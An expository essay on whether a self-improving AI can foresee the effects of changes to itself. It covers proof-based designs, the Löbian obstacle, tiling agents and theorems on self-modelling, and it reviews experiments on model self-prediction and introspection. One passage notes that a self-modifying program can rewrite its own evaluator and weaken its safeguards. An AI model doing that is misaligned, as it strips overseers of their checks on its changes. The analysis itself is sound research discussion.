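Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements by their simple standard. One way to prove this uses a fixed program that scores 1. Replacing any program that scores 0 with this one is an improvement. If the gate accepted every such replacement given a suitable proof, a computer could list all the programs that score 0 by trying every possible proof. It could also list the programs that score 1 by running all programs side by side. Every program would eventually appear on one of the lists, which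 would solve the halting problem. The number of missed improvements can't be finite, because the designer could then add them to the gate as exceptions and it would miss none.

The difficulty in this argument comes from the old program, because under any set of axioms, some programs run forever but cannot be proved to do so. A gate with a deadline would count a program that runs forever as a failure. Schmidhuber similarly replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events.

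He also argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests, without proof. A Gödel machine can use test results too, but only after proving from its axioms that they make the change worthwhile on average. That proof depends on the axioms about the environment, and nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove what a change to a large network's training will do.

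Proofs are more practical for narrower claims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models justifies another look at programs that modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, designers can prove properties of the system even though it keeps changing. For instance, they might prove that no version will ever delete a user's files, even if they can't tell whether each version is better than the last.

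### The Löbian obstacle

A designer that relies on proofs has a further problem if its successor relies on them too. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from its axioms, T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general assurance. For any action b,

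if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

Although the agent already relies on T, its safety proofs would be worthless if it could prove the assurance for every action. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S. The agent could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

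1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Add to T the assumption that S is false, and call the result T*.
3. In T*, it follows that T does not prove S, because otherwise S would be true.
4. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so T* contains a contradiction.
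6. Assuming that S is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves S.

The agent can still check any proof that the successor shows it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an agent could even supervise a smarter successor this way, as long as the successor submitted every action for approval. The obstacle arises when the agent must vouch in advance for proofs it has not seen.

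The agent can give the assurance for a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be some basic axioms, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, and the series ends there. Each agent has weaker axioms than its maker, even if it is more capable in every other way.

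Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The problem is most serious for an endless series. An agent that started with T₄₉ could approve all 49 generations needed for a hundredfold increase at 10% per generation. Starting at a high level adds little difficulty, because each extra level adds only another assumption of the same form. But the designer has to choose the number of levels at the start, and no later agent can increase it by proof.

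*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists the Löbian obstacle alongside a related problem, the procrastination paradox. If a system can show that making a change later is as good as making it now, it may put the change off. The same reasoning will apply at every later moment, so it may never make the change.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

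People often rely on machines whose actions they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that they could still reason about how it searched through possible moves, and so justify believing that it was trying to win and was good at it. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do.

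Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about other minds, especially one's own later versions. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

Such reasoning could reduce the problem of unforeseen side effects. In the extension of Fisher's model, the designer has to foresee effects one by one, which is unnecessary if the designer can show that a successor searches competently for good actions. But it is unclear whether anyone can show that for a given system. Deep Blue's programmers had written its search procedure themselves, and the rules of chess defined winning exactly. An AI that changes its successor by training has no comparable procedure to inspect.

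Several researchers tried to get around Löb's theorem by replacing proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, devised a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. The system's information about its own probabilities can be arbitrarily precise, but never exact.

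The sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below one half" creates a paradox. If the system knew it gave the sentence 40%, it would have to conclude that the sentence was true and raise the probability to 100%. If it knew it gave 60%, it would have to conclude that the sentence was false. The system resolves the paradox by giving the sentence exactly 50% and remaining unsure whether the figure is slightly below that. However, Demski and colleagues point out that no real computer could run the system.

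Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer to a real reasoner. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to settle, such as whether a program will output 1. The probabilities work like prices for bets, and the method ensures that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. But this guarantee concerns the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious weakness for an agent that has to judge an important change now.

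Demski and colleagues also ask when an agent will choose not to modify itself. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

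In their main result, an agent can either force a particular choice on its later self or leave that choice open. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing a later choice is worth the same as making that choice freely, because the world is assumed to reward only what the agent does.
2. No forced choice is worth more than the best combination of a choice now and a choice later.
3. The agent expects its free choice later to do at least as well as the later part of that best combination.
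4. So the agent never strictly prefers to force the choice.

The agent knows only the rule it will use to make later choices, not what it will choose, so the proof does not require it to predict its own actions. But the proof depends mostly on the third step, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that a self-modification can alter only one later choice and cannot set off further self-modifications, and they call such restrictions severe.

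*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note that builds on this proof, allows for some error in the agent's estimate in the third step. The same error carries over to the conclusion, so an agent that may misjudge the value of its later choice by 5 points may value changing itself up to 5 points more than staying as it is. This preference goes away only if the agent's foresight improves as it learns, so that the error shrinks towards zero for every self-modification it could make.

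Tiling results are also about stability. They show when an agent has no reason to change its own decisions, but a self-improving AI has to recognise when a change would make its successor better.

### Certainty and good odds

The theorems of Rice, Löb and Moser apply to every designer, from a simple test script to a machine far more intelligent than any person. They do not get stricter as designs become more complex, so they give no reason to expect a designer's foresight to grow more slowly than its complexity. They also concern guarantees that hold for every possible program, but real designers judge only the candidates they have, and they can favour designs that are easy to check.

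Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows how much a designer's knowledge of a design can help. A learner asks a teacher for the answers to particular numerical inputs and tries to work out a rule it can then apply without the teacher. The learner knows that the rule looks at some selection of the input's last three binary digits and answers 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s.

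Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers, but the two rules disagree about the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1, 2 and 4 instead, it would have learned which digits mattered and known the right answer for every number.

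The number of tests is the same in both cases. Certainty about infinitely many inputs comes from knowing the form of the rule and choosing tests to suit it. Lu also proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary code, for reasons similar to those behind Rice's theorem. Lu states that the results do not limit the rate of self-improvement.

In Lu's experiments, giving up certainty made the task much easier. In one set of 600 trials, only 1% of the inputs came from the full range of cases. A learner that aimed for an error rate of at most 2% could do without its teacher in about 91% of the trials, and its average error was 0.3%. A learner that waited for certainty, using whatever inputs came up, could do so in about 5% of them.

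Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that no computable procedure can soundly and completely certify that an agent has general intelligence, even if the agent runs the procedure on itself. Majumdar concludes that schemes for recursive self-improvement are ill-posed if they rely on certifying their own generality. But few schemes need such a certificate, since an AI that can correctly tell, nine times in ten, whether its successor is better at research can make progress without one. Majumdar's other results are more troubling in practice, because they show that an agent can meet a standard on one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix.

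Errors also matter more in a long series. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of doing hidden, lasting harm, the chance that at least one of 49 generations does so is about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate must be about 0.1% per generation, or a tenth of that for a series ten times as long. The rate can be higher if later versions find and repair some of the damage. But if the series has no end and some harm can't be repaired, no fixed error rate above zero is low enough.

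Experience so far suggests that how well changes are checked matters a lot in practice. According to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where a formal verifier checks the results and weakest where a system assesses itself. The survey attributes failures such as self-confirming loops to weak checks. Choosing research directions, which still involves people, is at the top of its hierarchy.

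Yampolskiy addresses most directly whether foresight keeps up with complexity. He suggests that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex, so a system that can analyse itself completely at first could lose that ability as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. His example is a squirrel, which cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. But he offers no proof, and the example doesn't show that self-understanding declines with complexity, since people understand their own brains far better than squirrels understand theirs.

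He does offer an argument that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can modify itself so that it solves a problem, the modification could count as part of its solution, so the program could already solve the problem. By this reasoning, a child who can learn algebra already knows it. The argument treats everything a system could become as part of what it is, and so leaves out the process of self-improvement.

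Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the short description "start with the first version and run n rounds" specifies the nth version. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge. This does not follow, because a short description can specify a system with a lot of usable knowledge, as a small genome does for a brain. The result also assumes that the program receives nothing from outside, but an AI that runs experiments learns from the world.

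## Theorems about a system modelling itself

Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle is a recent form of an old claim, that nothing can understand something as complex as itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain classifies sensations, argued for it roughly as follows:

1. To explain a thing, a mind has to classify it, which means responding differently to each of the ways in which it can vary.
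2. An apparatus that classifies things must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies.
3. So a mind can fully explain only things that are less complex than itself.
4. No mind is less complex than itself, so no mind can fully explain itself.

Hayek thought people could explain the principle on which the brain works but could not work out in detail what a particular brain will do.

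The second premise is somewhat persuasive. An object with ten yes-or-no properties can be in 1,024 states. A device that sorts such objects needs a different response for each state, so it needs at least ten switches, plus the wiring that sets them. But a device can handle a complex thing one part at a time. A reader commenting on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter can be short and still simulate a program of any length, because the extra complexity is in the data it reads. Similarly, a person with enough paper and time can check a design too complex for anyone to hold in mind.

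Even if Hayek's argument were sound, it wouldn't show that a self-improving AI's foresight falls behind its complexity. Every version is exactly as complex as itself, so his conclusion applies equally to all of them. The argument would rule out perfect self-knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect later versions to understand a smaller share of their own design.

Yampolskiy gives another version based on memory. A system that needs all its memory to model itself has none left to record the result, and if it adds memory, it must model that too. This limits a system's ability to model its complete state at a given moment, but a designer mostly needs to know the design, which can take up far less memory than the complete state.

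### A machine that carries its own blueprint

Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* traces Hayek's views on complexity largely to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Around the time Hayek was writing, the mathematician John von Neumann worked on the related puzzle of why machines seemed able to build only simpler machines, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on forever.

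Von Neumann imagined a container full of standard parts, and a machine made of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The copier duplicates the tape, without interpreting what is on it.
2. The constructor follows the instructions on one tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
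3. The controller attaches the other tape to the new machine and releases it.

In von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, the tape that describes the machine doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies the tape instead of building it from instructions. A system can therefore carry a full description of its own design.

Von Neumann also believed that complexity has a "critical size". Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and published after von Neumann's death, he wrote that above this size the process could become "explosive". However, he had no exact measure of complexity and described it as "the potentiality to do things".

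According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve, rather than just copy itself, which even crystals do. Suppose the machine's tape also describes an extra part, such as a tool. A random change to the tool's description gives every descendant a different, possibly better tool, while a random change to the copier's description usually makes the offspring sterile. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a later formal treatment, defines a rank for an entity's ability to produce others like itself and proves that in most cases each generation has a lower rank than its parent.

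Von Neumann's machine has a complete description of itself but no foresight. Its more complex descendants come from copying errors, so the odds that a change is useful are those in Fisher's model. A line of machines must reach the critical size to stop losing complexity, but reaching it does not help a machine predict which change to its tape would be useful.

### A program that reads its own code

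The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved, in 1938, a general result about descriptions of this kind. Consider the instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. The quoted part works like von Neumann's tape, since the reader writes it out twice, once plainly and once in quotation marks.

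Kleene's recursion theorem extends this trick to anything a program might do with its own code. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a program x into one that outputs the length of x, then e outputs its own length.

The procedure f can also produce a program that simulates x. Then e simulates itself, which Nigel Cutland called introspection. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds its theory of self-improvement on this construction. It limits the simulation to T steps, because a program simulating its whole run would have to simulate its own simulation, and the simulation inside that, and would never finish.

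This kind of self-knowledge gives less foresight than it seems to, because the program's simulation of itself always lags behind its actual run. If simulating one step takes ten steps of work, then after a million steps the program has reproduced only the first 100,000 steps of its run.

A program gains more by simulating a changed copy of itself, which shows what the change does without anyone adopting it. But this is a form of testing, and a step-by-step simulation takes at least as much work as running the copy. If an AI's successor needs three months of training on all the available chips, a faithful simulation of that training on the same chips also takes at least three months. To have foresight, the AI must predict the result with less computation than that.

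### Why no program can always outrun itself

Many programs' answers can be forecast in fewer steps than the programs take to give them. If a program counts to a billion and then answers "yes", anyone who reads the code knows the answer before the counting ends. But no forecasting method can do this for every program. Suppose that F is a program that takes the code of any yes-or-no program and always forecasts its answer correctly in fewer steps than that program needs to give it.

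1. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program D that obtains its own code, runs F on that code and then gives the opposite of F's forecast.
2. D runs F from start to finish and then does a little more, so D always gives an answer.
3. F's forecast for D must be correct, since F is always correct.
4. But D's answer is the opposite of the forecast, so F is wrong about D, and no such F can exist.

The trick that defeated the perfect gate in the previous section also works against an AI's predictions about itself whenever the AI can run its own forecaster. Someone only has to tell it, "Forecast your answer to this question, then give the opposite answer."

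Yampolskiy suggests that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first. The proof supports this for some questions, but not for most. If an AI wants to predict whether its successor will answer more than 900 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, one unpredictable question makes little difference. The proof also applies equally to a ten-line program and the largest AI system. It concerns perfect self-prediction, so it doesn't show whether imperfect predictions get better or worse as systems grow.

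### How complex a good predictor must be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) connects a predictor's ability to its complexity. The paper covers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit, and it assumes they have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Complexity here means algorithmic complexity, measured in bits.

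For any predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. If its first guess is 0, the sequence starts with 1. If it then guesses 1, the next digit is 0, and so on. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a short routine that reverses each guess, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, where c is a fixed number.

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less must therefore have a complexity greater than n − c, which means roughly n or more. Making the guesses partly random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor considers less likely. Legg notes that the argument also works if the measure of complexity includes computing time.

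He also showed that a predictor with a complexity of roughly n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits, plus a constant, are enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. Its code includes the number of these programs that produce digits forever, so it can wait for that many. But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs, more than any computer could ever run, and no general method can work out how many of them go on forever.

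Legg's theorem implies that if a designer had to predict every pattern up to a given complexity, its own complexity would have to grow at least as fast as the patterns' complexity. A designer whose complexity grew as fast as that of its designs would meet this requirement, while one of fixed complexity would eventually fail.

The theorem is a much weaker limit on a designer that has to predict one particular design. Legg points out that a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning. A designer that knows the form of its designs can likewise predict things far more complex than itself, as Lu's learner did after choosing the right three questions. And when a system of many interacting parts has a short specification, the theorem allows a simple predictor, provided it has enough time.

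### What a closed self-improver can gain

Legg's result raises the question of whether a system can make itself more complex in the sense his theorem requires. A bound by the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney implies that it can do so only very slowly without outside help, because the algorithmic complexity of its successive versions grows at most logarithmically.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list post about recursive self-improvement, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents raise their own intelligence. He excluded agents that change at random and are selected by an outside test, and agents that receive outside information about how to improve. Three months later, in a message preserved in the thread *A model of RSI*, he announced that he had written such a program and called it "rather trivial".

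In Mahoney's definitions, as reported by Yampolskiy, a program has a goal if its score on some measure never falls and keeps rising as it gets more time. Roughly, one version improves on another if it scores higher in the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs the code of a better version, which does the same, without end.

Very simple programs can meet this definition. Suppose the goal is to output the largest possible number, and the score is the number itself. Given t steps, version 1 outputs t, version 2 outputs 2t, and version n outputs n × t. When asked, each version also outputs the code of the next. The series improves forever, but its versions differ only in the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to store at version one million.

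Even in a series of far more capable AIs, the first version and the number of rounds of self-improvement are enough to specify any later version. The millionth version therefore has at most about 20 bits more algorithmic complexity than the first, plus a constant. Doubling the number of rounds raises this limit by one bit.

Another commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* mentions both this kind of limit and Legg's theorem. Together they put a ceiling on a closed self-improver's foresight, if we measure foresight by the highest complexity up to which the system can learn every sequence. By Legg's theorem, this level cannot exceed the system's own complexity by more than a constant, and a million rounds of closed self-improvement add at most about 20 bits, plus a constant, to that complexity. The system can therefore hardly raise its ceiling. If it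 starts far below the ceiling, it can still gain much more than 20 bits by making better use of what it already contains.

But neither result accounts for time. The same discussion compares AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, after one game and after 10²⁰ games. The two versions differ by about four characters of code, which give the number of games, but the first is a beginner and the second would be superb. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an earlier post, adds that random noise has the highest algorithmic complexity, so an increase in complexity is a poor sign of increasing intelligence. Most of what a self-improving AI could gain by working faster, or by drawing conclusions it has not yet reached, doesn't count towards Mahoney's bound.

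The bound does correctly rule out gaining facts through self-improvement alone. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, an AI cannot find out how it landed by building a cleverer successor. Similarly, if the effect of a new training method depends on features of the data that nobody has examined, an AI cannot foresee that effect by rewriting itself. It has to look at the data or run an experiment.

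Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, that no system with a fixed starting state and fixed rules can generate information that is not already implicit in them, and that connecting a finite number of such systems does not change this. For example, a thousand AI researchers cut off from the outside world would learn nothing about a coin that none of them has seen, even if they shared everything they worked out.

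A real AI laboratory, however, gets information from outside. A terabyte of experimental records can contain up to eight trillion bits of new information, while a closed system gains 20 bits in a million rounds. Mahoney himself suggested, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, that such a system might need a model of its environment. The bound is therefore a good reason for a self-improving AI to keep experimenting, but it gives little reason to expect the AI's foresight to stall.

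### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that a self-improving AI has a critical size like von Neumann's, and that it depends on self-knowledge. They call it the introspection threshold. Introspection here is a system's ability to simulate its own workings accurately enough to find and correct its faults. This takes a self-model, a representation of itself that the system can run on imagined inputs, compare with what happens and use to choose changes. They claim informally that below a critical level of this ability, errors accumulate and progress stalls, while at or above it, every round of self-improvement can bring real gains.

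Several theorems concern programs that consist of a body, which does the work, and a complete description of the body. In each round, such a program reads its own code, simulates it for up to T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified successor.

One theorem is that a program like this can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program works through all possible texts in order of length, accepting every change, until it has stored the target program's code. It then replaces itself with that code. Reaching a particular 100-bit text this way could take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rounds. The search has no foresight, and most of the programs along the way are no better than the first.

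Another theorem goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a program can write anything it chooses into any part of itself, without being given its own code from outside. Even to leave itself unchanged, it must output its whole code correctly, so it must contain a complete description of itself. This follows almost directly from the definition. The conditions are strong, since an AI could improve for a long time without being able to make every conceivable edit. A company can also give the AI its code, though Zhang and colleagues would then count it as dependent on outside support.

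They also show that if the evaluator accepts only changes proven useful, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and shares its guarantee. It then has the same difficulty finding proofs.

None of these theorems establishes a threshold between decline and lasting improvement. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, and acknowledge that their results do not guarantee gains in performance or show how any existing AI model works. They have no single measure of a system's complexity that would let them locate the threshold, and they leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual.

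These theorems are more informative about how self-knowledge passes from one version to the next. As long as a change leaves the core of the program intact, the successor also has a complete, up-to-date description of itself, because the program writes a new one each time. Each new feature appears once in the body and once in the description, so the description grows in step with the design. Foresight does not automatically keep up, because the successor inherits only the ability to read its own code and may be worse than its predecessor at predicting what a change to that code will do.

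The evaluator may also inherit damage, because it is part of the code that the program can rewrite, and a bad change can weaken the evaluator that should have caught it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safeguard is secure only if it is stored where the program cannot write.

### Complete descriptions and usable ones

Zhang and colleagues separately claim that current AI systems' attempts to improve themselves stall because their self-models are too coarse to predict their own behaviour. They give several reasons. A large language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, take up far more space than the text it can read at once. Some systems rewrite the software around a model but leave the model itself unchanged. And when a model describes itself, it may be repeating what people have written about AI.

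The diagnosis is plausible, but the stalling is weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues note that models often fail to correct their reasoning when no outside source supplies the right answers. They also discuss model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on the output of earlier models, which they say would harm even a system with a perfect self-model. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that improves only the self-model, and their review includes none.

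A coarse self-model can be more useful than a detailed one. A file of all a model's weights completely describes the trained network and determines every answer it can give, but nobody can tell from it what another month of training on different data would do. An engineer's rule that a certain kind of data usually makes a model better at programming leaves out almost everything about the network, but it can help in choosing the next experiment.

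To be useful for foresight, a description has to be accurate about the question being asked and quick to use. Legg's universal predictor is too slow, although its code would fit in a short paragraph. Von Neumann's tape is not enough because it describes how to build the machine, not what a different machine would do. The explanations of principle that Hayek thought possible come closer to meeting both requirements, if the principle covers the change the designer has in mind.

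Whether a usable self-model can keep up depends on how fast the number of things it must represent grows. Suppose a designer can track 100 interactions per part, so that the self-model grows in proportion to the number of parts. The table shows what happens if every pair of parts interacts in a way that matters.

| Parts | Interacting pairs | Interactions in the self-model | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
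| 1,000 | about 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 1 million | 2% |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 10 million | 0.2% |

If each part interacts with only 100 others, however large the design, there are 50 interacting pairs per part, and the same self-model covers all of them at every size. Real designs lie in between, and a designer can also do well by covering only a small share of the interactions, if it picks the ones that matter most. No theorem about self-reference determines how many interactions matter in a trained network, or how many of them a model can predict, so researchers have to measure both.

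## Experiments on whether AI models can predict themselves and their changes

Some experiments test how well an AI model predicts its own behaviour, and others test its foresight about changes to AI systems. Most of the experiments tested a few models at a single point in time, so they measure those models' skill but not whether foresight grows as fast as complexity.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

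*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The researchers asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

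An observer who had seen enough of the model's behaviour might get these questions right too. To test this, the researchers gave each model extra training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and gave a different model, acting as the observer, the same amount of training on that model's behaviour. They then tested both on sets of prompts that the training had not covered.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the observer |
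|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so general weakness does not explain its poor predictions of Llama. More data did not help much either. In a separate run, its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4o did need training to predict itself well, however. Before training, it answered 32.6% of the questions about itself correctly, little better than always giving the most common answer.

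Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Early layers of the network may work out the response ("Fuji"), and later layers may then extract the property ("u"). This would explain why the models failed on long responses. When they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also did not always beat the observer on short answers. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a user's pressure 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

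A model's ability to predict itself has little direct use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can run the model and see what it does. A designer needs to know about a version that does not exist yet, and one of their experiments comes closer to that. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts as well. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its self-predictions had partly adjusted to the change, although nobody had trained it on questions about its new behaviour. However, GPT-4o made these predictions after the change, and the experiment did not test foresight, the harder task of predicting beforehand how training on Claude's answers would change it.

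The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over its observer, while GPT-4o and Llama had advantages of 13 or more. Models' ability to predict themselves seems to have grown with their general capability, but these models are too few and were released too close together to show how fast it grew.

### Whether the advantage is self-knowledge

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence that 21 open models had privileged access to their own states. They compared a model's answer to a question such as whether a sentence is grammatical with the probability the model assigns to that sentence, which researchers can measure directly. If models had privileged access, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a model with nearly identical knowledge, but they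 did not.

Song and colleagues also point out a weakness in comparisons between very different models. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better only because it answers every question in its usual way. Binder and colleagues had the models in each pair predict each other, which rules out one model being the better predictor overall but doesn't rule out this effect of similarity. Their experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour has the same limitation, since the training could have changed both the behaviour and the predictions.

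Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested theirs without such training. Training may therefore produce a narrow ability that does not appear on its own. If so, each new version of a self-improving AI would need to be trained in self-prediction again, or at least tested to see whether it still has the skill.

A model's explanations of its own choices can also be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, recounts an experiment in which the correct option came first in every example the model saw. The model started to favour the first option, but when researchers asked why, it usually gave other reasons. In a 1977 psychology study, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

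### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey avoided the problem of the observer by changing a model's internal state directly. Researchers can identify a pattern of network activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add that pattern while the model works on something else. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. On control trials, he added no pattern.

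Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the pattern and correctly named the concept. It did so immediately, before it had written enough text to infer the concept from. Some other models also succeeded, but less often. Lindsey warns that the wording of the question may have led the model to embellish details, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, used a similar test and told the model that half the trials would be controls, so a model that always claimed to notice something would be wrong half the time. A separate AI model judged from each answer whether the tested model had detected the planted thought and named it correctly.

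This is better evidence than self-prediction that some of a model's reports depend on its internal state. But models succeed only some of the time, with a signal that researchers planted, and the reports concern the network's present state. An ability like this might help an AI notice that a change had disturbed something inside it, but it would not let the AI predict which change would do so. The result also does not locate the introspection threshold that Zhang and colleagues conjectured.

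### Explaining the parts of a network

Models can also study a network from the outside. In OpenAI's 2023 paper "Language models can explain neurons in language models", GPT-4 tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each word, then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Using only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's responses to other passages, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real responses. Explanations for just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most explanations scored poorly.

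More capable explainers got higher scores, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. But the method worked less well on larger networks. A self-improving AI would face both effects at once, and the study could not show which would be larger if the explainer and the network grew together.

Individual neurons are hard to explain because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have since looked for "features", patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a single concept. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than GPT-2. They thought that these were a small part of the concepts in the model, and that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computation than training the model did. Even a complete set of features would not show what further training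 would do, and neither would a file of the model's weights.

### Forecasting the results of AI experiments

The most direct tests of foresight ask a model to predict the result of a change to an AI system and then compare the prediction with the actual result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked a language model which had performed better. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, when the model's training data ended.

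Without extra training, leading models scored close to the 50% expected from one random guess per pair, and GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. However, an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas, so guessing at random for each ordering would have scored 25%. After training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, and with a tool for finding relevant papers, GPT-4.1 scored 77% on 1,585 test pairs.

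Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave each pair to five of them, who each spent about nine minutes on it. Of 45 difficult pairs, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority of the experts got 22 (48.9%). The best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, got 27. The comparison shows that the task is hard for people too, but it is too small to establish how far ahead the system was.

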